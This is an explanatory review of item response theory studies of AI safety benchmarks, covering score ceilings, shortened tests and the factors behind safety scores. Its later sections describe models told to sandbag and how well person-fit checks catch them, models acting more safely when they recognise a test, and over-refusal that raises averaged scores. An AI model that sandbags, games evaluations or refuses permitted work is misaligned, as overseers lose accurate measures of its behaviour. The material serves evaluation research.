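More data would help more than better software. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* proposes scoring multiple-choice items by the probability the model gives to the correct option, instead of as 1 or 0. This distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess, but it requires access to those probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues noted in 2021 that often only a leaderboard's organisers have the item-by-item results, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be standard.

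Even full publication would provide results from too few strong models. A researcher who wants to separate the ten strongest has only those ten in the relevant ability range, and several probably come from the same families. Results from hundreds of weaker models would do little to calibrate the items on which the ten disagree, because the weaker models would fail nearly all of those items.

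## Six safety benchmarks with many scores near the maximum

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on questions about science, mathematics and common sense. Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same method to six safety benchmarks, and on some of these, models' scores are much closer together. A model must answer 19,902 items to complete all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | What one item asks of the model | Models scoring above 0.95 |
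|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | To carry out a request that a law or company policy treats as risky | 0 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | To respond to an attack that a person wrote to draw out harmful content | 67 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | To help with a harmful task, such as a cybercrime | 19 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | To choose the right answer to a question about health, law, ethics, bias or privacy | 0 |
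| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | To answer a blunt request about something severely harmful, such as making a bomb | Some |
| WMDP-Bio | 29 | 1,273 | To answer a biology question that bears on making a weapon | 0 |

A model's score is the share of items on which it gave the response that counts as safe. Spagliardi and colleagues ran SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio themselves and took the results for the other four benchmarks from HELM, a family of public leaderboards at Stanford University. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues write in *HELM Safety* that they set up the HELM safety leaderboard because developers were each reporting results on their own narrow choice of tests.

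On those four benchmarks a language model judges the responses, and Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it got the judge's top grade. This matters most for AIR-Bench, which has three grades. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer, and 0 for real help with the risky task. Spagliardi and colleagues' scoring therefore treats an ambiguous answer the same as real help.

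### Why the scores are so high, or aren't

The attacks in Anthropic Red Team come from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which released 38,961 attacks by people trying to get harmful output from the company's models. HELM replays about 1,000 of them as fixed prompts, without adapting them to the model being tested. Because the prompts were written to attack older models, and a live attacker can try something else after a refusal, a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would resist a person attacking it today.

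HarmBench has a similar history. According to its entry in AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a Stanford collection of item-by-item results from 270 benchmarks, the original evaluation wrapped each harmful request in 16 kinds of attack, whereas HELM sends the request unchanged. The 19 models that scored above 0.95 therefore did so on the easier version. One of the 81 models in AIMS's data got the same result on all 400 items, so its ability has no finite estimate without a prior.

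The best models scored near the maximum on SimpleSafetyTests from the start. In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models without a safety instruction. Two gave no unsafe responses, two more gave one each, and the worst responded unsafely to 69% of the prompts. So the test could easily tell bad models from good ones but couldn't rank the good ones. Its creators meant it as a first check and wrote that a clean score shows only that the test found no risks.

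The three benchmarks on which no model scores above 0.95 aren't necessarily harder than the others. On WMDP-Bio, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model that guesses at random among four options scores about 0.75. The scoring almost guarantees that no model will exceed 0.95, because that would require answering fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25% right.

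The highest achievable score on SafetyBench may be slightly below 100%. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *SafetyBench*, checked a sample of 100 questions on which GPT-4 agreed with the answer key. They found 97 of them correct and considered that good enough to leave the rest of that group alone. If the sample is typical, a model that always chose the best answer would still lose around 3 points to faulty questions. When the benchmark came out, guessing scored 36.7% in English and GPT-4 scored 88.9%, so GPT-4 already had less room to improve than the 11.1-point gap to 100% suggested.

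### What the ability scale adds at the top

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can still separate models whose raw scores are close together. Their main evidence is Anthropic Red Team, where the 67 models scoring above 0.95 have estimated abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. They point out that two models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 would seem similarly safe by raw score but can differ by nearly five units in estimated ability.

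However, these two models don't seem similar once we count their failures. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses and a score of 0.999 means one. If the items are independent, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 6.5 responses. The actual difference is 42, so the raw score is enough to tell these models apart.

Much of the five-unit gap comes from the shape of the ability scale. Suppose all 1,000 items had the same difficulty and discrimination. Leaving out the prior, a model's estimated ability would be

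θ = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Only the score varies between models in this formula, so θ can't contain any information about them that the score lacks. The formula stretches the top of the range. With a = 1.5, going from 43 unsafe responses to 44 lowers the estimate by 0.016 units, while going from one to two lowers it by 0.46. One extra unsafe response therefore changes the estimate 29 times as much at the top, and so does one mistake by the judge.

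Real items differ, so the 2PL does use something beyond the score. In the procedure that Spagliardi and colleagues followed, the estimate is the value of θ that solves

θ + Σ aⱼPⱼ(θ) = Σ aⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is 1 if the model passed item j and 0 if it failed, and the lone θ on the left comes from the prior. The right-hand side is the sum of the discriminations of the items that the model passed, which is how models with equal scores can get different estimates.

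Weighting items by their discrimination helps break ties, which are common on Anthropic Red Team. With 1,000 items, only 50 different scores above 0.95 are possible, and 67 models score in that range. If two models each fail one item, the model that failed the less discriminating item gets the higher estimate, though noise in the fitted discriminations may determine which model that is.

In any case, the reordering is slight. On all six benchmarks, the rank correlation between ability and raw score is 0.97 or higher.

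Spagliardi and colleagues also didn't test whether the reordering improves on the raw ranking. They judged their shortened tests by the rank correlation between models' results on the short test and their raw scores on the full one. This treats the raw ranking as correct, so any case where IRT ordered models correctly and raw scores didn't would count against IRT. A better check would be to split the items in half, estimate abilities from each half, and see whether the 67 top models rank in the same order.

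### Why estimates at the extreme rest on few items

A test gives little information about the ability of a model that passes nearly every item. Under the 2PL, an item's information is a²P(1−P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. This is at most a²(1−P), and 1−P is the model's chance of failing the item. If all items have the same discrimination, the test's total information is therefore at most a² times the expected number of failures.

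With a = 1.5, the items provide at most 97 units of information about a model expected to fail 43 of them, so its standard error is at least 0.10. For a model expected to fail one item, they provide at most 2.25 units, and the standard error is at least 0.67. With standard errors this large, it takes a gap as big as 42 failures to tell two models apart clearly. If all the items were alike, models with one and three unsafe responses would be about 0.73 apart, less than the standard error of their difference (0.77).

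The prior also has more influence on the estimates for models that score near the maximum. It contributes one unit of information however many items a model takes, which is about 1% of the total for the model with 43 expected failures and almost a third for the model with one. The prior is centred on zero, six units below the top estimate on Anthropic Red Team, so it lowers the estimates for the best models.

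It also fits this cohort poorly. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 puts 12% of models above 1.19, but on Anthropic Red Team, 67 models (87% of the cohort) are at or above that level.

Adding more easy items would hardly help. With a = 1.5, a thousand items at b = 0 provide about half as much information about a model at θ = 6 as a single item at b = 6.

### The spread of discrimination as a forecast

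Adaptive selection should help most when a few items are much more informative than the rest. Spagliardi and colleagues measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of a benchmark's fitted discriminations divided by their mean. The CV would be zero if every item separated models equally sharply. A high CV usually means that many items separate models poorly and a few separate them sharply.

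The CV ranges from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.97 on WMDP-Bio. By this reasoning, an adaptive test should improve only a little on random selection for SimpleSafetyTests, but a lot for WMDP-Bio, SafetyBench and AIR-Bench.

The researchers set aside 10 models at random, fitted the items to the remaining models, and used short tests to rank the 10. They did this for 70 to 100 random splits per benchmark. The target was a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test. The table gives the results at the length where the adaptive test first reached the target or, for SafetyBench, where the researchers stopped searching for it.

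| Benchmark | CV of discrimination | Items used | Adaptive | Most evenly split items | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| WMDP-Bio | 0.97 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

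(The random column shows the better of two versions, one that scores models by ability and one by the share of safe responses.)

The CV predicts the gains poorly. SimpleSafetyTests has the lowest CV and one of the largest gains, while the gain on WMDP-Bio, which has the highest CV, is only 0.04. The comparison is rough because the test lengths differ, and at short lengths adaptive selection beat random selection on SafetyBench, as the CV would suggest. Spagliardi and colleagues call the CV a rule of thumb and accept that it misses something on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Noise may also be a problem, because errors in estimating discrimination can add to its apparent spread, and the two benchmarks with the highest CVs are also the two with only 29 models.

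### What the shortened tests can and can't do

In the current version of the study, six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items were enough to reach the target, a reduction of 99.9%. An earlier conference abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues reported a 99.7% reduction, which would be about 17 items. This difference is a reason not to rely much on the exact number.

Random selection did almost as well as the adaptive test on AIR-Bench, reaching 0.93 with 38 items, compared with 0.94. Choosing 38 prompts at random uses 99.3% fewer prompts than the full benchmark, and it requires no fitted item parameters or question-selection software. Most of the saving is possible because AIR-Bench's items largely rank models the same way, so any small sample can achieve it. Spagliardi and colleagues add that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items. The adaptive test soon uses them up, and random selection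 catches up by about 50 items.

A correlation of 0.90 is also a lenient target. If a short test ranked 10 models and swapped every neighbouring pair (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation would still be 0.94. The 10 test models were a random draw from a mixed cohort. When AIR-Bench came out, refusal rates among 22 models ranged from 15% to 89%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Six items may be enough to separate the safer models from the less safe ones, but the results don't show that six items could rank the ten safest.

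On HarmBench, choosing items carefully brought no benefit. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models vary too little, which makes the benchmark easy to compress. This explanation is strange, because models that differ only slightly are normally harder to rank with a short test. It seems at least as likely that the 58 models outside the top group differ widely, so almost any 17 items would put them in roughly the right order.

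The adaptive test failed most clearly on SafetyBench. After 19 items it was at about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection. The two methods were level after around 70 items, and random selection reached the target after about 556. The adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after more than 3,000.

Calibration is one possible cause. With 10 of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to fit two parameters for each of 11,435 items, so many of the high discrimination estimates that the adaptive test selected for were probably due to chance. The random tests support this explanation. One version of random selection used the same fitted parameters to estimate ability and still reached 0.97, so the parameters did little harm until the program used them to pick items.

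SafetyBench also covers seven quite different subjects, so an adaptive test will neglect some of them if the items that best separate models cluster in a few. Requiring the selected items to cover the full range of difficulty raised the correlation to 0.91, which suggests that a narrow selection was part of the problem. The researchers acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

The fixed short tests did about as well as the adaptive ones in several cases, with the advantage that every model takes the same items. One method adds items one at a time, each time choosing the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. It matched the adaptive test on HarmBench and came within 0.01 on SimpleSafetyTests. A cruder method ranks items by their total information across all models and takes the top ones. On Anthropic Red Team it reached only 0.68 with 51 items, against 0.91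 for the adaptive test, probably because the items it selected were informative about the same few models.

The simplest method selects the items on which the cohort splits most evenly between safe and unsafe responses, which requires no IRT. At the lengths in the table, it matched or beat the adaptive test on four of the six benchmarks and did worse on AIR-Bench and WMDP-Bio. It is a reasonable starting point for a team that has a modest cohort and doesn't want to fit thousands of parameters.

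How much money shortening a benchmark saves depends on the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run all of SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio on 29 models, or less than $4 a model, so shortening multiple-choice tests like these hardly seems worth the trouble. Tests that need a human or a strong language model to judge each response cost more. But SimpleSafetyTests has only 100 prompts, and its main use is as a minimum standard. For a model that passes every prompt, cutting the test to 20 randomly chosen prompts would raise the upper limit on its failure rate from 3% to 14%.

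### Two verdicts on AIR-Bench

Spagliardi and colleagues found that no model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench and concluded that it is less prone to ceiling effects for the models they studied. AIMS lists *AIR-Bench 2024* as saturated, though it lists *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a set of safety ratings, as not saturated. The AIR-Bench entry gives no threshold for saturation, so we can only infer why AIMS and Spagliardi and colleagues disagree.

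The two groups may define saturation differently. A cutoff of 0.95 identifies scores near the maximum possible. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score, which could be well below 1. AIR-Bench includes requests for medical, financial and legal advice, which models seldom refuse, and Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything may not be ideal. If the best models all score around 0.90 because they answer such requests, the benchmark could be saturated by the second definition with no score above 0.95.

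Grading could also matter, because AIMS keeps the intermediate grades that Spagliardi and colleagues converted to zeros. A model that refuses 92% of requests and gives ambiguous answers to another 7% scores 0.92 on their scale, but 0.955 if ambiguous answers get half credit. The datasets also differ in size, with 66 models and 7,723 items in AIMS and 82 models and 5,694 items in the study.

AIR-Bench has enough items to detect fairly small differences. For two models scoring around 0.89 on 5,694 independent items, a gap of about 1.1 percentage points would be statistically significant. The items aren't fully independent, though, because Zeng and colleagues rewrote each base prompt twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority. If each prompt and its two rewrites behaved like a single item, the gap would have to be about 2 points to be significant. AIR-Bench can still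 separate the leading models if their scores differ by more than that, but counting the scores above 0.95 doesn't measure those differences.

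## What the remaining differences on safety benchmarks measure

If one model scores 85% on a safety benchmark and another scores 80%, the higher-scoring model may refuse more harmful requests. It may also refuse more requests of every kind, understand the questions better, or recognise that it is being tested. A single score doesn't show which of these explanations apply, but comparing results across many items and several benchmarks can narrow them down. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, collecting one response from each model to each item.

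### How many items separate no models

Their results also suggest that most safety items can help compare models. Cleaning removed only 188 of the 5,255 items, including some without usable scores. When the researchers limited part of the analysis to the 134 models with a valid score on every item, only 12 more items had the same score for every model.

Items with exactly the same result for every model are therefore rare in this cohort. But scoring mistakes also make results vary, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the items tell models apart. If all 192 models respond safely to an item but the scorer gets 1% of responses wrong, there is an 85% chance that at least one result will differ from the rest and the cleaning will not remove the item.

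Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, many of the items, but they give no count of these items and no distribution of difficulties. Another of their results roughly limits how many such items there could be. They fitted an IRT model with a single ability to all 677,370 responses from the 134 models and reported its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded results. This works out to −0.39 per response, where perfect prediction would give 0 and assigning every result a probability of one half would give −0.69.

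Predicting from each item's pass rate alone can't beat that fit, because the IRT model could have ignored ability and made the same predictions. The average item must therefore be at least as unpredictable as one that 87% of models pass. So at most about 61% of the items can be nearly uninformative, with pass rates above 95% or below 5%. The real share is probably well below that, because reaching 61% would require every other item to split the models exactly in half.

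The cohort includes no Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation and only the mini and nano sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The paper also doesn't give a separate count for the strongest models in the cohort, but the item-by-item results are public, so anyone could make one.

Comparing models in pairs gives more encouraging results. For 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs, a 40-item test could tell the two models apart on at least one benchmark. Over half of the other 41 pairs were versions or sizes of a model from one company. The models in these 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, and no pair disagreed on fewer than 284.

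Some of that disagreement is noise. When the researchers ran the same models again, the median model's result changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items (about 200 items).

### Three factors behind eight scores

To find out what the differences had in common, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden traits that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and the three they settled on explained 77%.

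| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual literary styles | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
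| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity model | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for stock phrases | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful in context | Search for stock phrases | 200 | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness is the clearest of the three. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so running both adds little to running one. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77, which means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that resemble them.

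This tendency doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. A correlation of −0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, so a model could still do better than most on both kinds of request.

The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness overall, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness and contextual harm have a correlation of 0.65, so models that score high on one usually score fairly high on the other.

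The evidence for exactly three factors is mixed. One version of a standard test supported three factors and another supported two. When the researchers fitted all the items together instead of working from eight abilities, one criterion favoured two factors, but predictions for held-out models improved with a third factor and slightly again with a fourth. The researchers consider it well established only that there are at least two factors.

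The researchers acknowledge that the names are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests, yet it falls under truthfulness. AdvBench consists mostly of blunt requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd name for what it shares with Health-ORSC.

Scoring methods may explain some of this. The researchers used each benchmark's own method, and the factors match the methods. All four benchmarks under refusal strictness used language models as judges, while both benchmarks under contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, used searches for stock phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words would lose points on both of these, regardless of how it handles contextual harm. With only eight benchmarks, the match could be a coincidence. Scoring all the responses with the same judge would help settle the question.

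### Raising an average by refusing more

A developer who wants one safety score will probably average several benchmarks. The table below shows how the scores can change when a model becomes stricter. The scores are invented, but the item counts used for the last row are real.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80% | 95% |
| SORRY-Bench | 80% | 95% |
| AHB | 80% | 95% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 70% | 40% |
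| Average of the four benchmarks | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Average over all their items | 75.2% | 68.4% |

The average of the four benchmarks rises by almost 4 points, although the model now refuses 60% of the harmless requests instead of 30%. Three of the four benchmarks give credit for refusing, so the gains on those three outweigh the loss on OR-Bench-Hard. A model that refused everything would average 75%, which is higher than the average of a model that scored 74% on every benchmark.

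If every item counts equally, the same change lowers the average by nearly 7 points, because almost half the items come from OR-Bench-Hard. Neither average is more correct, since choosing the weights means judging how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one. The people who choose the weights often don't state that judgment.

An average is also harder to measure when it combines benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then estimated the models' ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items. The estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ranking. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counted in a model's favour on all three, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness consistently, but it is a poor target to maximise because a model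 that refused everything would get full marks.

The researchers recommend reporting abilities separately where benchmarks diverge and justifying the weights in any average. Publishing the scores for harmful and harmless requests side by side would be enough to show the change in the table.

### Where random selection catches up

To shorten the tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to find items whose high discrimination wasn't just luck. An item that divides the cohort perfectly has no finite best estimate of discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits it better. Their priors pull these extreme estimates toward ordinary values and leave most others unchanged. In the split-half check described earlier, the top 25 items on HarmBench kept 38% of their apparent discrimination without priors and 76% with them, slightly more than on AdvBench. Choosing items by the corrected estimates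 therefore still selects some that scored high by luck.

The researchers chose items using 75% of the models and tested the selection on the other 25%, repeating this for 20 random splits. For each factor, they built a fixed test of 25 items and compared it with random sets of the same size, drawn from the same benchmarks in the same proportions.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
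|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In a blog post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. Errors that small would give rank correlations above 0.99, so the figures make more sense as fractions of the full score. If so, a typical error for refusal strictness is 4.7 percentage points, and two models whose scores differ by less than that could easily swap ranks.

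Choosing the items instead of drawing them at random helps most with truthfulness and hardly at all with contextual harm. The three tests together have 75 items, less than 2% of the suite. Drawing 75 items at random would save as much testing and do nearly as well on two of the three factors.

Adaptive tests have the largest advantage over random tests when both are very short. With about ten items each on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, adaptive tests had errors 18–34% lower than random tests and reproduced the models' rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. By 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection at predicting full scores on five of the eight benchmarks.

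For an average of all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed, adaptive selection kept its advantage over random selection up to a larger number of items. Random selection needed roughly 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptively selected ones, and the two methods were about equal beyond 100 items.

In practice, the choice is therefore between about 10 adaptive items and 50 random ones. For a team that checks a model many times during training, running about a fifth as many items could justify the work of calibrating them. A team that tests a model once before release could run the 50 random items and avoid depending on the fitted parameters.

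### Answer patterns that don't fit

The same fitted parameters can help check whether a score is believable. An IRT model gives a probability for every pattern of passes and failures, and a person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a test-taker's pattern is for someone of their estimated ability. In human testing, a very unlikely pattern can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

Suppose a model's ability gives it a 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% chance of passing five items. It then has a 37% chance of passing only the three easiest items and about a 1 in 80,000 chance of passing only the three hardest. Both patterns earn a raw score of three out of five, but an auditor should look into the second.

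Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on models that they had instructed to sandbag, meaning to misrepresent their usual behaviour on a test. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, whereas sandbagging often means doing badly on purpose. Some models received the instruction for every HarmBench item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only for items containing a trigger phrase. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

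| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| Every item | 11 of 31 |

A model that is more cautious on every item mostly looks like an ordinary model with higher ability, so the person-fit check usually misses it. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate works better. This comparison caught 84% of such runs with a 40-item test, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of each kind of sandbagging.

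Those rates are impressive, but the false alarms limit how an auditor could use a flag. If 5 models in 100 were selectively sandbagging, person-fit would flag nearly all of them, along with nine or ten honest models. The sandbagging models in the tests were also all following an instruction, and the researchers expect models trained to evade detection to be harder to catch.

Person-fit statistics can't flag a model that passes every item, because that is the pattern expected of a very safe model. Comparing a model's scores over time also requires an earlier estimate that wasn't inflated. If the model behaves unusually well whenever it detects a test, its earlier scores will be as misleading as its latest one.

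### Models that recognise a test

Benchmark prompts often look artificial, and models can sometimes detect this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that if models react to such cues, their safety scores are upper bounds on how safely they would behave in use.

The easiest sign of evaluation awareness to study is a remark such as "this appears to be a test" in a model's reasoning before it answers. In 2026 work from the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom found that models that made such remarks tended to behave more safely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that they also found a causal effect in one case, where awareness raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5 on the safety benchmark FORTRESS.

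Remarks about being tested are also becoming more common in newer open models. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares OLMo-3-32B-Think with OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning but was otherwise the same. The later version mentioned being tested about twice as often. If models refuse more often when they recognise a test, part of any safety gain between two such versions could come from better recognition.

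However, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found in a 2026 study that remarks about testing in the reasoning of several open models had little effect on the models' answers. They inserted such remarks into the reasoning and also compared runs with and without naturally occurring ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also discusses this study.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They located the 5,000 neurons, the small computing units inside a network, whose activity changed most when a model wrote about being tested. They then held those neurons at their average values from the rest of the model's reasoning. This reduced the share of responses that mentioned testing from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

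One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused less often, even in runs where its output didn't mention a test. Written mentions of a test accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing.

On this account, adding or deleting a remark should change little, because the remark is mostly a by-product. But the result also weakens the case that recognising a test causes refusal. The neurons contribute to refusing directly, so switching them off could reduce refusals even if recognising a test had no effect.

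IRT can't correct for any of this. If a model refuses more often on every item because it recognises the benchmark, the extra refusals raise its estimated ability just as greater safety in ordinary use would.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A model may also score well on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), before the IRT studies. The title refers to presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety.

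Researchers combined 14 capability benchmarks into one capabilities score, weighting each by how strongly it was associated with the others. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and scores on each safety benchmark. They used 24 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 22 chat models, which were also trained to follow instructions.

For chat models, the correlation between capability and safety scores was 0.83 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, 0.80 on the ETHICS benchmark of moral judgment and 0.77 on SafetyBench. On one group of direct harmful requests from HarmBench, however, the correlation was 0.08 for chat models and −0.51 for base models. More capable models therefore tended to be less safe on these requests only if they had not yet been trained as assistants.

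Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) returns to the question with individual items. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, analysed more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, using results from 100 open-weight models. Its method is multidimensional IRT, which gives each model several abilities instead of one. With two, the usual formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

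where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item depends on each, and d is how easy the item is. A question with a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero measures only the first ability, whatever the benchmark's name suggests.

Ai2 didn't specify what each benchmark was meant to measure, but the fit produced two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two. The table shows how strongly benchmark scores correlate with each dimension. It leaves out plus and minus signs because the direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary.

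| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

HarmBench mostly measures what its designers intended, except for its copyright questions, which ask for things like song lyrics and have much less to do with safety.

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores almost entirely reflect reasoning ability. In one question about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, a model might choose the wrong person because of a stereotype about age or because it misread who did what. Ren and colleagues had found that the link to capability depends on the type of question. Among base models, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9 with capability when the text supplied the answer, but only 0.25 on ambiguous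 questions, where the model should say that it can't tell. The ambiguous questions are therefore a better test of bias.

WMDP scores correlate even more strongly with reasoning, but negatively. Because a wrong answer counts as safe, more capable models get worse scores on its questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.86 to −0.87 for the three subjects among chat models, almost the same as Ai2's result from a different cohort. Deliberately removing dangerous knowledge from a model can also produce a high WMDP score, but among ordinary models a high score is mostly a sign of weaker capability. The benchmark can still help track how much dangerous knowledge models have.

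XSTest mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with a nearly equal number of similar requests that are dangerous. A model that fails 20 of its 450 items by refusing harmless requests scores 95.6%, the same as a model that fails 20 by helping with dangerous ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry lists the benchmark as saturated, but separate scores for the two kinds of request would still show which mistakes remain.

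ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language about social groups, correlates only weakly with either dimension. Its average score is 92%, and Ai2 describes it as fairly saturated. When scores bunch near the top, more of the remaining differences are noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. A benchmark could also correlate weakly because it measures something separate from both reasoning and safety. Ren and colleagues similarly warn that a low correlation with capability may only mean that a dataset is too small to detect progress.

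Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' truthfulness factor might partly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores follow capability closely, and a suite made up entirely of safety benchmarks has no reasoning test to reveal this. The two studies scored TruthfulQA differently, so Ren and colleagues' finding may not apply to the factor. Adding a few reasoning benchmarks to the suite would test whether it does.

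### Removing the right items and the wrong ones

Ai2 also used its estimates to shorten the benchmarks. It ranked the questions by how well they distinguished stronger models from weaker ones and kept a mix of easy and hard questions. Keeping 10% of the questions gave nearly the same results for the models' underlying abilities as the full set, and keeping 50% was often closer still. Ai2 had fitted its estimates on these same benchmarks, which probably made the task easier.

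BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would pass a held-out question with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% when assuming that each model would do as well on every question as it did on the benchmark overall. However, a plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on held-out questions. The extra detail from BenchMIRT is more useful for studying questions than for deciding which model is ahead.

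All 100 models came out by March 2025. Every current model may pass the questions that separated these 100 well, so a test shortened with these estimates could be saturated from the start. Ai2 accepts that newer models may behave differently and that another mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

It also warns that someone could use the rankings to weaken a test. Suppose a benchmark has 160 harmful requests that nearly every model refuses and 40 that separate safer models from less safe ones. A model that refuses all of the 160 but only 10 of the 40 scores 85%. If its developer removes the 40 most informative items, the model scores 100% on a test that is 80% as long as the original. Ai2 argues that existing tools already make this possible and that knowing what each question measures is worth the risk. An outside reviewer could detect the change by running the removed items,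 but only if the developer says which ones they were.

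## Sixty language-model benchmarks tested for saturation

Studying individual items requires every model's result on every item, but most public leaderboards report only total scores. Akhtar and colleagues therefore designed a measure of saturation that needs just the top scores and the number of items. They applied it to 60 text benchmarks to find out how common saturation is and which design choices might delay it.

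The 60 benchmarks came mainly from the reports that major developers publish with new models. A search of 186 highly cited papers from 2022 to 2025 added only two more. The sample therefore represents famous benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to do well on, and the rate of saturation among obscure ones could be quite different. Most of the 60 benchmarks test capabilities. Of the safety benchmarks discussed so far, the sample includes only AIR-Bench and TruthfulQA.

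### Saturation and stagnation

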